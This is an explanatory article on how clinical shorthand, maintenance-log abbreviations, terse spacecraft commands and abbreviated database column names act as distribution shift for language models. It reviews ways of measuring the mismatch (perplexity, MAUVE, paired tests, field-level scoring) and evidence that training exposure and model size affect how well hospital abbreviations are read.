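# Domain Jargon and Terse Commands as Distribution Shift for Language Models

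## What operational language is and why models find it unfamiliar

Operational language is the shortened, specialised language people use while they run a system. Doctors write it in patient notes, mechanics in repair logs, flight controllers in orders to spacecraft, and programmers in the names they give to database columns and sensor readings. They drop grammar, shorten words to a few letters and assume the reader already knows the job.

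Large language models learn mostly from web pages, books and articles, which people write for strangers. Developers now connect these models to hospital records, maintenance systems and databases, where a model must turn a clipped phrase into the right record, setting or action. Such operational language is an unusually clear case of distribution shift, the statistical term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use.

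### Three forms of operational language

A terse directive is an order cut down to the words its usual audience needs. One example is "Resume prophylactic penicillin orally", from the hospital discharge summaries that Marsh and Sager (1982) processed by computer in *Analysis and Processing of Compact Text*. A doctor with the chart can act on this order, although it omits the dose, schedule and patient.

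An enumerated name comes from a fixed list that a system accepts. *NameGuess* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2023), a study of abbreviated column names, gives the example of a bank's customer table, which might use c_name for the customer's name and acc_bal for the account balance. A heating system might use WtTp for water temperature. These names must be matched exactly, so a query that asks for account_balance fails if the table has only acc_bal.

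Specialist abbreviations are looser. In a doctor's note, the expansion, or full phrase, of EOMI is "extraocular movements intact", which means the patient's eyes move normally. Mechanics improvise more. *MaintNet* (Akhbardeh, Desell and Zampieri, 2020) reproduces four lines of an aviation maintenance log in which "baffle" appears as BAFFLE, BAFLE, BAFL and BAF.

A short clinical note can leave out a lot. *Diagnosing our datasets* (Jia, Sontag and Agrawal, 2025) gives the example "27 yo M p/w CP", which means "A 27-year-old man presents with chest pain." The writer has dropped the article, reduced "year-old", "man" and "chest pain" to initials, and shortened "presents with" to "p/w". The paper compares the note with the kind of sentence that medical exams use, in which the man "presents to urgent care". The note leaves out the location, which a colleague in the same department knows but a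 list of abbreviations would not supply.

### Why people write this way

Clinicians use shorthand because they often have little time for paperwork, according to Jia and colleagues. Software can also limit how much people write. *Plant Memory* (Raj, 2026) describes maintenance records from a rice-processing plant in which the short description has room for 40 characters. This leads to entries such as "Parb.- Dryer elevator brg chng", which means a bearing change on the dryer elevator in the parboiling area. Zhang and colleagues also attribute abbreviated column names to length limits in database software. But the limit they cite is 256 bytes, which is far too long to force anyone to write c_name, so habit and ease of typing must also be reasons.

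In *Building Metadata Inference Using a Transducer Based Language Model*, Waterworth, Sethuvenkatraman and Sheng (2022) studied the names of sensors and settings in building control systems. They point to scarce device memory and the wish to save keystrokes as reasons the names are so short. Across more than 200 commercial buildings, they saw engineers keep only initials, cut off the ends of words, delete vowels, or keep just the first and last letters, then join the results without spaces. One building uses ZnT for "zone temperature", and another uses RmTemp_Setpt for "room temperature setpoint". Engineers tend to use the same abbreviations throughout a building, but the abbreviations differ considerably between buildings. Some names are also hard to divide into parts. AHU-01A can be the name of an air handling unit, but in AHU-01AhrsMd the unit is AHU-01 and the second A begins "after hours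 mode".

Marsh (1983) observed in *Utilizing Domain-Specific Information for Processing Compact Text* that people who are free to write in fragments leave out whatever they believe the reader can reconstruct. They do this especially when writing for others in the same field. Sharp (2022), in *Teaching Computers to Read 'Industry Lingo'*, similarly describes industry jargon as shorthand for passing on complex ideas and directives with minimal effort. People also shorten what they type to chatbots, even though a chatbot has no experience of their workplace.

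A 40-character field makes writers abbreviate words, and a good glossary can expand the abbreviations. Writers who share a workplace with their readers can also leave out facts, which may exist only in another record or in someone's memory.

### Tokens and rare words

Developers train a language model to predict the next piece of text across a very large body of writing. At each point, the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, and training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. After this stage, called pretraining, developers usually train the model further on examples of instructions and good answers. Whatever meaning a model attaches to "fracture", or to its clinical shorthand "fx", comes largely from the contexts in which each term appears in its training text.

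Language models read text as tokens, which are strings of characters from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into these tokens. Common words usually have their own token, but rare words have to be split into fragments. "Temperature" may be a single token, while "WtTp" might become "W", "t" and "Tp". None of those fragments has much to do with water or heat, since each appears in many unrelated strings.

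Several studies connect this splitting with worse results. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide to language models for researchers, lists technical jargon and institution names among the affected terms. In experiments in *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025), models generally did better when every ordinary word in the input stayed whole. Tokenizers split more words in specialist text. In *Specialised or Generic?* (2025), a study of language models for radiology, a general tokenizer averaged 2.7 tokens per word, while one built for the task kept whole every word that appeared at least three times in the dataset.

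Splitting words into fragments is only part of the problem. The same radiology study found that pretrained models with general tokenizers sometimes came close to models with the specialised one. The likely reason, which the study offers as a conjecture, is that pretraining teaches a model how the fragments relate. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) found that models trained to follow instructions are surprisingly robust to sequences of tokens they never saw in training. A model can handle "fracture" in odd pieces because it has seen the word so often in training. It has seen far fewer examples of an abbreviation that is common in hospital notes but rare on the web, and Jia and colleagues found that a good deal of clinical jargon is like this.

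### Distribution shift

The idea has a simple formal statement. Let x be a piece of text and y its correct reading, and let p(x, y) be the probability of meeting the two together. Distribution shift then means:

p_train(x, y) ≠ p_use(x, y)

The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines distribution shift this way, with "test" in place of "use", and classifies shifts by what changes. The classification comes from factoring the probability as p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x), where p(x) is how often a text occurs and p(y | x) is how likely each reading is given that text.

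In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y | x) stays the same, so the inputs look different but their meanings don't change. EOMI is close to a pure case because it is far more common in hospital notes than on web pages but has the same medical meaning in both.

In concept shift, p(y | x) changes, so the same string means something else. *Large Language Models are Few-Shot Clinical Information Extractors* (Agrawal, Hegselmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of "Pt", which in a clinical note can mean patient, prothrombin time (a measure of how fast blood clots), physical therapy or posterior tibial. "CA" may mean cancer in a hospital and California almost everywhere else. Ordinary words also change meaning. *Technical Language Processing (TLP)* (Lukens, Sharp and Sexton, 2023), a tutorial for maintenance engineers, shows this using word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place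 words with similar surroundings close together. Vectors trained on news articles put "instrument" near woodwind instruments, stringed instruments and the organ, while vectors trained on excavator repair orders put it near "blown", "radio" and "cooler".

(Yang and colleagues also name label shift, in which the readings themselves become more or less common while the way people express each one stays the same. A cardiac ward, for instance, sees more chest pain than a general clinic.)

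Under covariate shift, a model lacks practice, and more examples from any source will help because the correct answer is the same everywhere. Under concept shift, more general text can make the model worse by strengthening the wrong reading. The amount of concept shift also depends on how much text counts as the input x. "Pt" alone has at least four readings, but "Pt reports" has one obvious reading, and the whole note removes most of the ambiguity. Names in databases and control systems often have no surrounding sentence to clarify them.

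### Sublanguages and technical language processing

Linguists were studying this kind of writing decades before large language models were trained on it. Zellig Harris called the language of a restricted subject a sublanguage. In his lecture *Subject-matter sublanguages*, he explained that when people say only what is relevant to one field, they combine words in such limited ways that the field develops its own word classes and even its own grammar. English allows both "polypeptides were washed in hydrochloric acid" and the same sentence with the two substances swapped, but Harris noted that a laboratory report would contain only the first.

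Marsh and Sager used this regularity to analyse hospital notes. In the eight discharge summaries they parsed by computer, 49% of the sentences were fragments, all of which belonged to six types, depending on what the writer had deleted. "Stiff neck and fever" lacks "patient had", and fragments of this type made up 63% of the total. "Brain scan negative" lacks only "was", and this type made up 22%. Six general patterns of meaning, such as a test followed by its result, covered the first document, and the other seven added no new ones. Marsh and Sager concluded that a program could restore the deleted words.

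Eight documents is a very small sample, and the program depended on a dictionary that linked each abbreviation to its full form and sorted medical words into 66 classes. Moving from one branch of medicine to another still brought 27% new vocabulary. Marsh compared the medical records with a small sample of Navy messages about equipment. Five of the six fragment types also appeared in the Navy messages, but in very different proportions. Fragments that lacked only a subject made up 2% of the medical fragments and 28% of the Navy ones.

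Some omitted words are also hard to recover. Marsh pointed out that a note that pain was "noted" in the hands and knees omits who noted it. In the physical examination section it must be the doctor, but in the patient's history it could be the patient, a relative or the doctor. So the patterns of operational language are regular enough to learn, but many hold only for one field, one site or one part of a form.

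Engineers have since made a related argument under the name technical language processing. *Technical Language Processing* (Brundage, Sexton and colleagues, 2020) says that researchers historically designed language software for non-technical text, and that industry then built on tools meant for other uses. It calls for dictionaries, datasets and methods specific to each engineering domain. *Adapting natural language processing for technical text* (Dima, Lukens and colleagues, 2021) blames, among other things, natural language processing's reliance on large standard collections of text. *Keyphrase Extraction for Technical Language Processing* (Dima and Massey, 2022) adds that technical fields often lack an agreed vocabulary and that some words exist only at a single facility.

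The tutorial by Lukens and colleagues shows how general tools go wrong on maintenance text. A routine clean-up step that deletes very common words may remove "not" from "Pump not workin g", which reverses the meaning. A tool may fail to connect "vlv" in "leakage in the CO2 vlv" with "valve". A reader can learn very little from "Pmp-01 Work Request per proc 343" without procedure 343. When Akhbardeh and colleagues processed aviation logs, a standard program for reducing words to their base form turned "left", as in the left engine, into "leave". Three general spellcheckers succeeded on 12%, 45% and 59% of the misspelt and abbreviated words in a sample, while a simple matching method with a dictionary of aviation terms succeeded on 97%.

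Most of these failures come from older software. Today's language models do not delete "not" before processing a sentence, and they usually read "vlv" as "valve". Procedure 343 is harder, because general skill cannot supply the contents of a document the model has never had. In October 2026, Raj was still warning that an assistant working from raw maintenance records invites "confident answers built on misread abbreviations", which the reader cannot check.

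### Grounding

Grounding means linking words to the particular object, parameter, record or action they refer to in a given system. This takes more than expanding abbreviations. The program that Waterworth and colleagues built to interpret sensor names read RAF_19_2 as "return air fan", which is what the letters stand for. But in that building the string was the name of a specific piece of equipment, and the program had labelled it as a description instead.

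An example from Zhang and colleagues shows how a fluent answer can use the wrong columns. A user asks for the names of all customers, sorted by account balance. The table's schema (its list of columns) includes the correct columns, c_name and acc_bal, but also customer_ID and account_type, which look more like the words in the request. A system that chooses columns by resemblance will write a query that lists customer numbers in order of account type. The query is well formed, so the database returns a list without an error message, and the user has to notice that it is the wrong list.

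Commands to machines raise the same problem with more at stake. *OrbitTAMP* (Takubo, Gammelli and colleagues, 2026) considers a command for a spacecraft to "approach the target slowly from the -V-bar" (from behind, along the target's direction of flight), circle it for two orbits and then withdraw to a distance of 50 metres. A human operator would find this clear, but trajectory software also needs the duration of each phase, the points the spacecraft should pass through and the limits on its path, which the command omits. In this design, the language model fills in only the plan entries that the command supports and marks the rest as unspecified. Planning software with a model of orbital motion then completes them.

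That arrangement keeps the model from inventing a flight path, but the model can still misread what the operator said. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (2026), a review that covers the system, cautions that an output with a valid structure but the wrong meaning can escape verification. The software can confirm that a spacecraft can fly a given path, but this does not show that the operator wanted that path.

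Researchers and engineers disagree about the remedy. Some would train models on operational language until they handle its abbreviations as well as ordinary words. Others would rewrite names and abbreviations in plain words before a model processes them. A third approach is to supply the meanings at run time by including a glossary, a schema or a description of the system with each request. Some expect the difficulty to shrink without special measures, because more capable models already work out much of this shorthand unaided.

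## How the mismatch is measured

These views lead to different predictions about when a model will fail, and testing those predictions requires measurement. Some measures compare two bodies of text and estimate how unfamiliar one of them is to a model, without needing any correct answers. Others count the model's mistakes on a task, which requires a correct answer for every item. Replacing the second kind with the first would save a lot of labour, and several recent studies bear on whether that is possible.

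### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, give the usual formula for a text of N tokens, u₁ to u_N:

PPL = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(uᵢ | u₁, …, uᵢ₋₁) )

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it.

In an invented example, a model reads "Set the water temperature" as four tokens and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.25. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 256, which is 4. On average, the model was as unsure as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. If "Set WtTp" splits into "Set", "W", "t" and "Tp", with probabilities of 0.5, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.025, the product is 1/160,000 and the perplexity is 20.

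Because perplexity is an average, a single unfamiliar abbreviation in a long note can have little effect on it, even when that abbreviation is the name of the drug. If 99 tokens of a 100-token note have a perplexity of 4 and the model gives the remaining token a probability of one in a thousand, the perplexity of the whole note is only about 4.2.

Most developers don't publish their training data, so researchers use perplexity as a stand-in for distance from it. Haller and colleagues checked this with OLMo, a family of models whose training text is public. Statements with higher perplexity did tend to contain word sequences that were rarer in the training text. (For clinical jargon, Jia and colleagues counted terms in training corpora directly.)

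Haller and colleagues took true and false statements and added typos, stray punctuation or odd word order. They tested how well a small classifier could tell true from false using the model's internal activations. The more these changes raised perplexity, the worse the classifier did. Translation into French and Spanish did not measurably raise perplexity, but it hurt the classifier more than the other changes did. So a model can predict a text easily and still handle it badly. In operational language, this probably happens with abbreviations such as "CA" for cancer.

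### Embeddings and MAUVE

An embedding is a list of numbers like the word vectors in the previous section, but for a whole text. Researchers usually compare two passages by taking the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction.

Comparing two whole collections is harder, because they can have the same average and still contain different kinds of text. *MAUVE* (2021) introduced a measure for this, originally to compare machine-written text with human text. The measure sorts the embeddings of all the texts into clusters and finds the share of each collection in each cluster, which gives two sets of proportions, P and Q. It then blends them in varying amounts, λP + (1 − λ)Q, calculates how far P and Q each diverge from every blend, and plots the results as a curve. The score is the area under the curve. A score near 1 means the two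 collections have much the same make-up, and a score near 0 means they hardly overlap.

MAUVE compares two collections of text as wholes and needs a large sample from each. A hospital could use it to measure how much its notes differ from a model's training examples, but not to predict which notes the model will misread.

### The LENS study

Seegmiller and Preum (2026) ran the largest test of these measures on real requests, described in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*. They call their method LENS (LLM Evaluation under Natural prompt Shift). The prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations between OpenAI models and users who shared their data in return for free access. Seegmiller and Preum kept the first message and reply from 479,000 English conversations.

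The prompts were divided by time (twelve equal periods), by type of user (how early people started and how much they wrote) and by geography (nine cities, states and regions, including California, Moscow and Tokyo). Each setting paired training prompts from one division with test prompts from another. Of the 192 settings, 64 were for time, 56 for user group and 72 for geography. The settings used 27 training sets in total, and fine-tuning three base models (Llama3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B) on each set produced 81 models.

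Each of these models was then compared with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Both answered 100 test prompts in each setting, and GPT-4o judged which reply was better, for a total of 57,600 comparisons.

The study used MAUVE, perplexity, the Δ-score and BLEU to measure the shift in each setting. The Δ-score is the chance that a random new prompt is at least as typical of the training prompts as a random training prompt is, so 0.5 means no shift. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words. Lower scores mean more shift on every measure except perplexity. For comparison, the last row gives the scores for pairs of random samples from the whole collection.

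| Type of shift | MAUVE | Δ-score | Perplexity | BLEU | Lost to oracle | Beat oracle | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.0100 | 0.24 | 44% | 37% | 16% |
| User group | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.0075 | 0.49 | 87% | 2% | 9% |
| Geography | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.0186 | 0.16 | 88% | 1% | 9% |
| Random samples | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.0086 | 0.57 | – | – | – |

The average loss rate across all settings was 73%, which the study describes as a large drop in performance. The loss rate is the share of comparisons that the oracle won. It does not measure a fall in accuracy, because most of these prompts have no single right answer. Two equally good models would each win as often as they lost, so the effect of time was modest, at 44% lost against 37% won, while the effects of user group and geography were very large.

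Within one type of shift, the measures predicted the losses to some extent. As the gap between training and test periods grew, MAUVE scores fell and loss rates rose. Training on prompts from Tokyo and testing on prompts from California gave an unusually high MAUVE score for the geography settings, 0.54, and the models lost 77% of the time instead of the usual 88%. But Seegmiller and Preum give no correlation coefficients, so it's hard to say how strong the relationship is.

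The four measures failed to predict how performance would differ across types of shift. By all four, user groups were closer to the training data than later time periods were, yet the models lost to the oracle about twice as often on user groups. The experiment's design may explain part of this. For user groups and geography, all of the oracle's training prompts came from the test group. For time, they came from every period up to the test period, so many were no newer than the other model's training prompts, which gave the oracle a smaller advantage. Near-duplicate prompts may also have helped the oracle on user groups, since heavy users often sent the same template with small changes.

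Perplexity did worst. Its values stayed close to those for random samples, and for user groups the value was slightly below the random one. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that the models had already seen so much text in pretraining that little surprised them. (Their perplexities, around 0.01, must also be on some other scale, because the standard formula cannot give a value below 1.)

These shifts come from ordinary chatbot users, not control rooms. The examples include a request for a story set in a television series, instructions for an image generator and a question about DNA. The study is good evidence that distance scores don't always track failures, but its 73% figure is very weak evidence of how a model would do on maintenance logs.

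### Can a distance forecast failure?

The best case for measuring the mismatch as a distance comes from Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models*. They used eight models with public training data and six sets of reading questions based on Wikipedia. Wikipedia keeps every past version of an article, so they could ask the same question about different versions of a passage. For each version, they measured the embedding similarity between the passage and the text of the same article in the model's training data.

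Accuracy generally fell as similarity fell. On one set of yes/no questions, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model scored 71.1% on the most similar passages and 12.5% on some of the least similar. Its score could fall well below 50% because the study had removed the questions each model could answer without the passage, leaving those it had first guessed wrong. The average correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.684. People who answered the same questions showed no consistent decline.

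The correlation is strong, but it is between averages for groups of passages, so it doesn't show that similarity can identify the individual passages a model will get wrong. The effect also depended on the task. The decline on HotpotQA, where the reader has to combine several facts, was less than a third as steep as on SQuAD 2.0, where the answer is usually a phrase in the passage.

Other results are weaker. In *Can We Reliably Rank Model Performance across Domains without Labeled Data?*, Rammouz, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) tried to rank 15 American cities by how accurately a classifier would spot offensive tweets from each, and 15 product categories by how accurately it would judge the tone of reviews. They had no correct answers for the new domains. A "semantic drift" score based on embeddings had an average rank correlation of 0.04 for the cities and 0.30 for the products, where 1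 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The score compared embeddings of labels, such as "positive", rather than of the tweets and reviews themselves, so this is not quite a test of the distances described above.

Rammouz and colleagues got better results on the tweets by showing language models examples of the classifier's past successes and mistakes and having them predict new ones. The best model, Gemma-3-12B, scored 0.635 on the tweets but −0.015 on the reviews, no better than chance. Accuracy varied little between product categories, with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, so small errors were enough to put them in the wrong order. Such forecasts work best when the differences are large, and may be less useful to an operator choosing between two similar sites.

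More detailed measures may help. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (2023) splits the shift into changes of vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning, and uses them to predict performance on single examples as well as whole datasets. The split suits operational language, where "BAFL" for "baffle" is a change of vocabulary, a missing "the" is a change of structure, and "Pt" for "physical therapy" is a change of meaning. There's no reason to expect all three to do equal harm. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how widely a model's internal vectors spread out on unlabelled text, and uses the spread to find the harder examples in a new field before anyone has marked the answers.

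These studies support using a distance to decide which text to test first, but not as a substitute for testing. How often a model fails also depends on the task and on whether the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear.

### When two texts look the same

A distance can also be zero when the danger is high. Workers at two plants might both write "close vlv 3", when valve 3 is on a steam line at the first plant and on a drain at the second. The correct action is different, but every measure above would find no shift because the words are identical.

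In the notation of the previous section, with z for the plant:

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | x, z) · p(z | x)

where the sum runs over the plants. If 90% of the training examples come from the first plant, a model that sees only the text will sensibly choose the steam line. At the second plant it will be wrong every time. Nothing about p(y | x, z) has changed, since each plant still means what it always meant. Only the mix of plants has changed, but to anyone who can't see z it looks as if the words have changed their meaning.

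Statisticians call z an omitted variable. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) describes two ways a variable can be omitted. It may lie outside the text, like the identity of the writer or, in this example, the plant. Or it may be in the text, where a human reader could see it, but get lost when a model turns the text into numbers.

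Both kinds undermine the standard way of estimating performance in a new setting without new answers. In that method, analysts take examples with known answers from the old setting and give more weight to those that resemble the new one. This is sound only if the features they use capture everything relevant that differs between the two. Lin and colleagues put a limit on the resulting error:

(estimated loss − true loss)² ≤ ρ² · C_Y² · C_D² · σ² · ν²

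The loss measures how wrong the model is. Analysts can calculate σ² and ν² from the data. σ² is the error that remains when they predict the loss from the features they have, and ν² is the average squared weight, which grows as the two settings become more different. The other three terms describe the omitted variables. C_Y is how much those variables would help to predict the loss, C_D is how much they would help to tell the two settings apart, and ρ is how closely the two effects line up. If C_Y or C_D is zero, the product is zero. So a missing fact biases the estimate only if, like the valve's location, it both differs between the settings and affects the errors.

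Analysts can't calculate those three terms without the missing information, so they have to assume plausible values. One way to choose these values is to hide a feature they do have and measure how much difference it makes.

Lin and colleagues tried this with GPT-4.1 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and on two altered versions of the same problems. One version changed surface details such as the numbers, and the other changed the logic. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both, with a larger error where the logic changed. Most of the simpler text representations they tried also showed almost complete overlap between the original problems and the logically different ones, even though the two sets required different reasoning.

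### Pairing the wordings

If distances can't settle the question, researchers have to test the model on operational language directly. In a paired design, they give the model the same task twice, once in plain words and once in operational language. They also keep the context the same, so an omitted variable such as the plant can't explain a difference in scores. Comparing scores on hospital notes and textbook questions wouldn't isolate the effect of wording, because the two also differ in subject and difficulty. Researchers can apply the paired design to databases by keeping the questions and records fixed and changing only how abbreviated the column names are.

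Pairing also makes better use of a small test. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that researchers comparing two models analyse the difference on each question, and the same arithmetic applies to one model and two wordings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gets 90 of 100 commands right in plain words and 80 right in operational wording. Treating the wordings as separate tests gives a gap of 10 points with a standard error of 5. If 11 commands failed only in the operational wording and one failed only in the plain wording, a paired analysis gives the same gap with a standard error of about 3.3, because the commands that came out the same both times no longer add noise.

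A model's answers can also vary from one attempt to the next. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) estimates that a paired comparison on 164 questions has a standard error of about 4 points, which falls to 1 to 2 points when researchers average several answers to each question. Adding more rewordings of the same command helps less than it seems to, because they are not independent tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) therefore resamples whole questions, with all their paraphrases, when it estimates uncertainty.

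The weak point of the design is that rewriting can change a text's content as well as its wording. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) compared clinical notes with versions rephrased by language models. The rephrased notes were shorter and easier to read, but they tended to drop mentions of medical devices and body parts and to add more general terms. If a model did worse on one version, the reason could be a missing mention of a device rather than an unfamiliar word.

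*Efficient Standardization of Clinical Notes using Large Language Models* (2025) is more encouraging. GPT-4 rewrote 1,618 physicians' notes and expanded about 16 abbreviations in each. A detailed review of 20 notes found no loss of clinical content, but a sample that small is compatible with a true loss rate as high as 14%. The two studies also tested different tasks, since expanding abbreviations is a narrower job than rephrasing a whole note.

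Even a careful expansion can give away part of the answer, because whoever expands "Pt" to "physical therapy" has already worked out what the abbreviation means in context. The performance gap between the two versions then reflects ambiguity as well as unfamiliar wording. A hospital may want to measure exactly this combined effect, but the gap doesn't show that the model had never learned the abbreviation.

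### Fixing the answer first

Researchers can avoid the rewriting problem through label-first construction, in which they fix the correct answer before writing the command. For their spacecraft commands, Takubo and colleagues first chose a mission and recorded it as a set of fields, leaving blank whatever the operator would not specify. Fixed templates then turned the fields into a sentence. They used no language model in either step, so no model could introduce errors into the reference answers or bias the phrasing towards its own style.

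The same fields can fill several templates. In one illustration, a formal command directs the spacecraft to circle the target "through the near-target operating region" and to put observation quality ahead of speed. The radio version is "Circumnavigate target, near-field. Prioritize observation quality over completion time, all phases." Both versions have the same reference answer because they are generated from the same fields.

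That makes a strict paired test possible, but the main experiment did not use one. Its radio commands described a fresh sample of missions, so differences between missions could partly explain a difference in scores between the radio set and the others. Template commands are also tidier than real ones. The radio command above leaves out articles, but it has no abbreviations or misspellings and states the priority in full. Researchers who collect real commands have to work out afterwards what the speaker meant, sometimes by guessing. Label-first tests avoid the guessing but are less realistic.

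### Scoring the answer

When a reference answer exists, the strictest score is exact match, the share of outputs that agree with the reference in every field. Field-level scores give partial credit. Takubo and colleagues define precision as the share of the model's filled-in fields that are correct, and recall as the share of the reference fields that the model recovered.

Consider an invented order to a building control system: "AHU-01 SAT 13 0600 wkdys". The writer wants air handling unit 1 to supply air at 13°C from 6 a.m. on weekdays. Two models might read it like this:

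| Field | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | AHU-01 | AHU-01 | AHU-01 |
| Setting | Supply air temperature | Supply air temperature | Space air temperature |
| Value | 13°C | 13°C | 13°C |
| Start | 06:00 | 06:00 | 06:00 |
| Days | Monday to Friday | (blank) | Monday to Friday |
| **Precision** | | 4/4 = 100% | 4/5 = 80% |
| **Recall** | | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |
| **Exact match** | | 0 | 0 |

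Both models got four of the five fields right, so both score zero on exact match and 80% on recall. Precision is 100% for Model A, which left the fifth field blank, and 80% for Model B, which filled it in incorrectly. Software can detect a blank field and ask about it, but Model B's order looks complete, and the system would try to cool the rooms themselves to 13°C. Model B's precision would also be 80% if its one error had been a start time a minute late, so a measure of consequences has to weight the fields as well as count them.

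Database queries need another score, because two queries can be written differently and return the same result. Execution accuracy is the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query. Unlike an exact text comparison, it doesn't penalise a model for listing conditions in a different order. But it can pass a wrong query that happens to return the right rows. If every pump fault this week was in building 2, a query that ignores the building will pass a test that asks for faults in building 2, but it will return the wrong rows once a pump fails in another building. Testers can catch some of these false passes by running each query on several versions of the database with different records.

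## The case for training models on operational language

The most direct remedy for unfamiliar language is to train the model on it. On this view, a language model misreads "AVSS" in a patient's note because it has hardly ever seen the abbreviation, and a new doctor might misread it for the same reason. The doctor learns it after a few weeks on the ward, and a model could learn it from a few thousand notes, after which it would not need a glossary or rewritten input.

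Developers can supply the practice in two ways, and many projects use both. In continued pretraining, they keep training a finished model to predict the next token, using raw text from one field. In fine-tuning, they train the model on examples of a task with the desired answers, such as snippets of notes paired with correct readings.

If lack of exposure is the problem, a model should do better on abbreviations that appear more often in its training text, and extra training on relevant text should help it read the rarer ones. Jia and colleagues tested both predictions on hospital abbreviations.

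### Two tests of hospital abbreviations

The older of their two tests, the Clinical Acronym Sense Inventory (CASI), has 500 snippets of clinical notes for each of 75 acronyms. The notes come from four hospitals affiliated with the University of Minnesota. The model has to work out what the acronym means in each snippet.

Some meanings of an acronym are much more common than others. In a cleaned version of the data, PT stands for physical therapy in 452 snippets, prothrombin time in 22 and posterior tibial in 21, so a program can do well by always choosing the most common meaning. In a 2022 test by Agrawal and colleagues on 41 of the acronyms, that strategy scored 79%. A model pretrained on millions of hospital notes scored 71%, although it did better on the rarer meanings. A version of GPT-3 with no special clinical training scored 86%.

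This weakens the case for training on operational language, but it isn't conclusive. GPT-3 was far larger than the specialised model, and because CASI is public, it may have been in GPT-3's training data.

Jia and colleagues made CASI harder by keeping at most 50 snippets for each meaning, which left 59 acronyms with 147 meanings, and by asking for the expansion without offering a list of choices. A snippet can still give away the answer. For example, a note might mention an "enterocutaneous fistula" and later call it an "EC fistula".

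They therefore built a second test, MedLingo, with as little context as possible. They searched 3,317 discharge notes from MIMIC-IV, a research collection of hospital records, for strings that looked like abbreviations. They chose 100, from common to rare, wrote a question for each with help from OpenAI's o1 model, and revised the questions by hand. Three language models judged the answers, so that "basic metabolic profile" could be accepted for "basic metabolic panel". The researchers settled the 4.6% of answers the judges disagreed on.

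### Counting what a model has seen

The next step was to estimate how many training documents use an abbreviation in its medical sense. A simple search for "CA" won't do, because most of the results will be about California. Jia and colleagues counted the documents that contain both the abbreviation and its expansion, took a random sample of up to 500, and had GPT-4o check how many really used the abbreviation in that sense. The estimate is:

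N̂ = (n_relevant / n) × N

Here N is the number of documents that contain both terms, n is the sample size, and n_relevant is the number of sampled documents that use the abbreviation in the intended sense.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40,000 documents contain both "CA" and "cancer". GPT-4o checks 500 of them and finds that 150 use "CA" to mean cancer. The estimate is 150/500 × 40,000 = 12,000 documents, give or take about 1,600 for sampling error.

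This count misses any document that uses "fx" for a fracture without writing "fracture". For MedLingo, the researchers made a second estimate from a sample of all the documents that contain the abbreviation, and kept the larger of the two. The second estimate can be very rough. If a million documents contain an abbreviation and only one of the 500 sampled is relevant, the estimate is 2,000, but the true number could plausibly be from about 50 to 11,000.

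### What the counts explain

The results supported the first prediction. On CASI, the rank correlation between the estimated count and a model's accuracy ranged from 0.56 to 0.72 across four models and three public collections of training text. Without the sampling step, the correlations were lower, between 0.44 and 0.66.

Hospital shorthand was also poorly represented online. For the MedLingo abbreviations, counts in hospital notes and in Dolma, one of the public collections, had a correlation of only 0.15, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 100 terms.

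| Abbreviation | Meaning | Uses in hospital notes | Estimated documents in Dolma |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVSS | afebrile, vital signs stable | 10,766 | 12 |
| ppx | prophylaxis | 20,231 | 594 |
| EOMI | extraocular movements intact | 179,351 | 875 |
| AFIB | atrial fibrillation | 82,950 | 111,475 |
| GBM | glioblastoma | 1,824 | 204,479 |

People write about brain tumours and heart conditions on the web, but rarely have a reason to write that a patient has no fever and normal vital signs. The other two collections contained no documents that used AVSS to mean this. In the main comparison, only Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the AVSS question correctly.

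Other research supports this. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models often need disproportionately more data to learn rare facts. On *LongTail-Swap* (2025), a test of rare words, accuracy fell sharply as words became rarer, and differences between models were up to 3.8 times as large on rare words as on common ones.

But exposure is only part of the explanation, because a larger model can evidently learn more from the same few examples. Jia and colleagues treat the four early LLaMA models as having the same training data, yet the larger ones interpreted much more of the jargon correctly. On MedLingo, accuracy was 54% for LLaMA 7B, 55% for 13B, 66% for 33B and 71% for 65B. (The number in a model's name is its count of parameters, the internal values that training adjusts, in billions.) On CASI, accuracy rose from 44% to 64%.

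Accuracy also depends on how often an abbreviation has other meanings in the training text. LLaMA 7B correctly read PAC as "post anesthesia care" 60% of the time, with only about 25 relevant documents in the training text. It never correctly read AMA as "advanced maternal age", which had 844, likely because AMA far more often means the American Medical Association, or "against medical advice" when a patient leaves hospital early. The document count doesn't include these competing meanings. LLaMA 65B got the same AMA snippets right 94% of the time.

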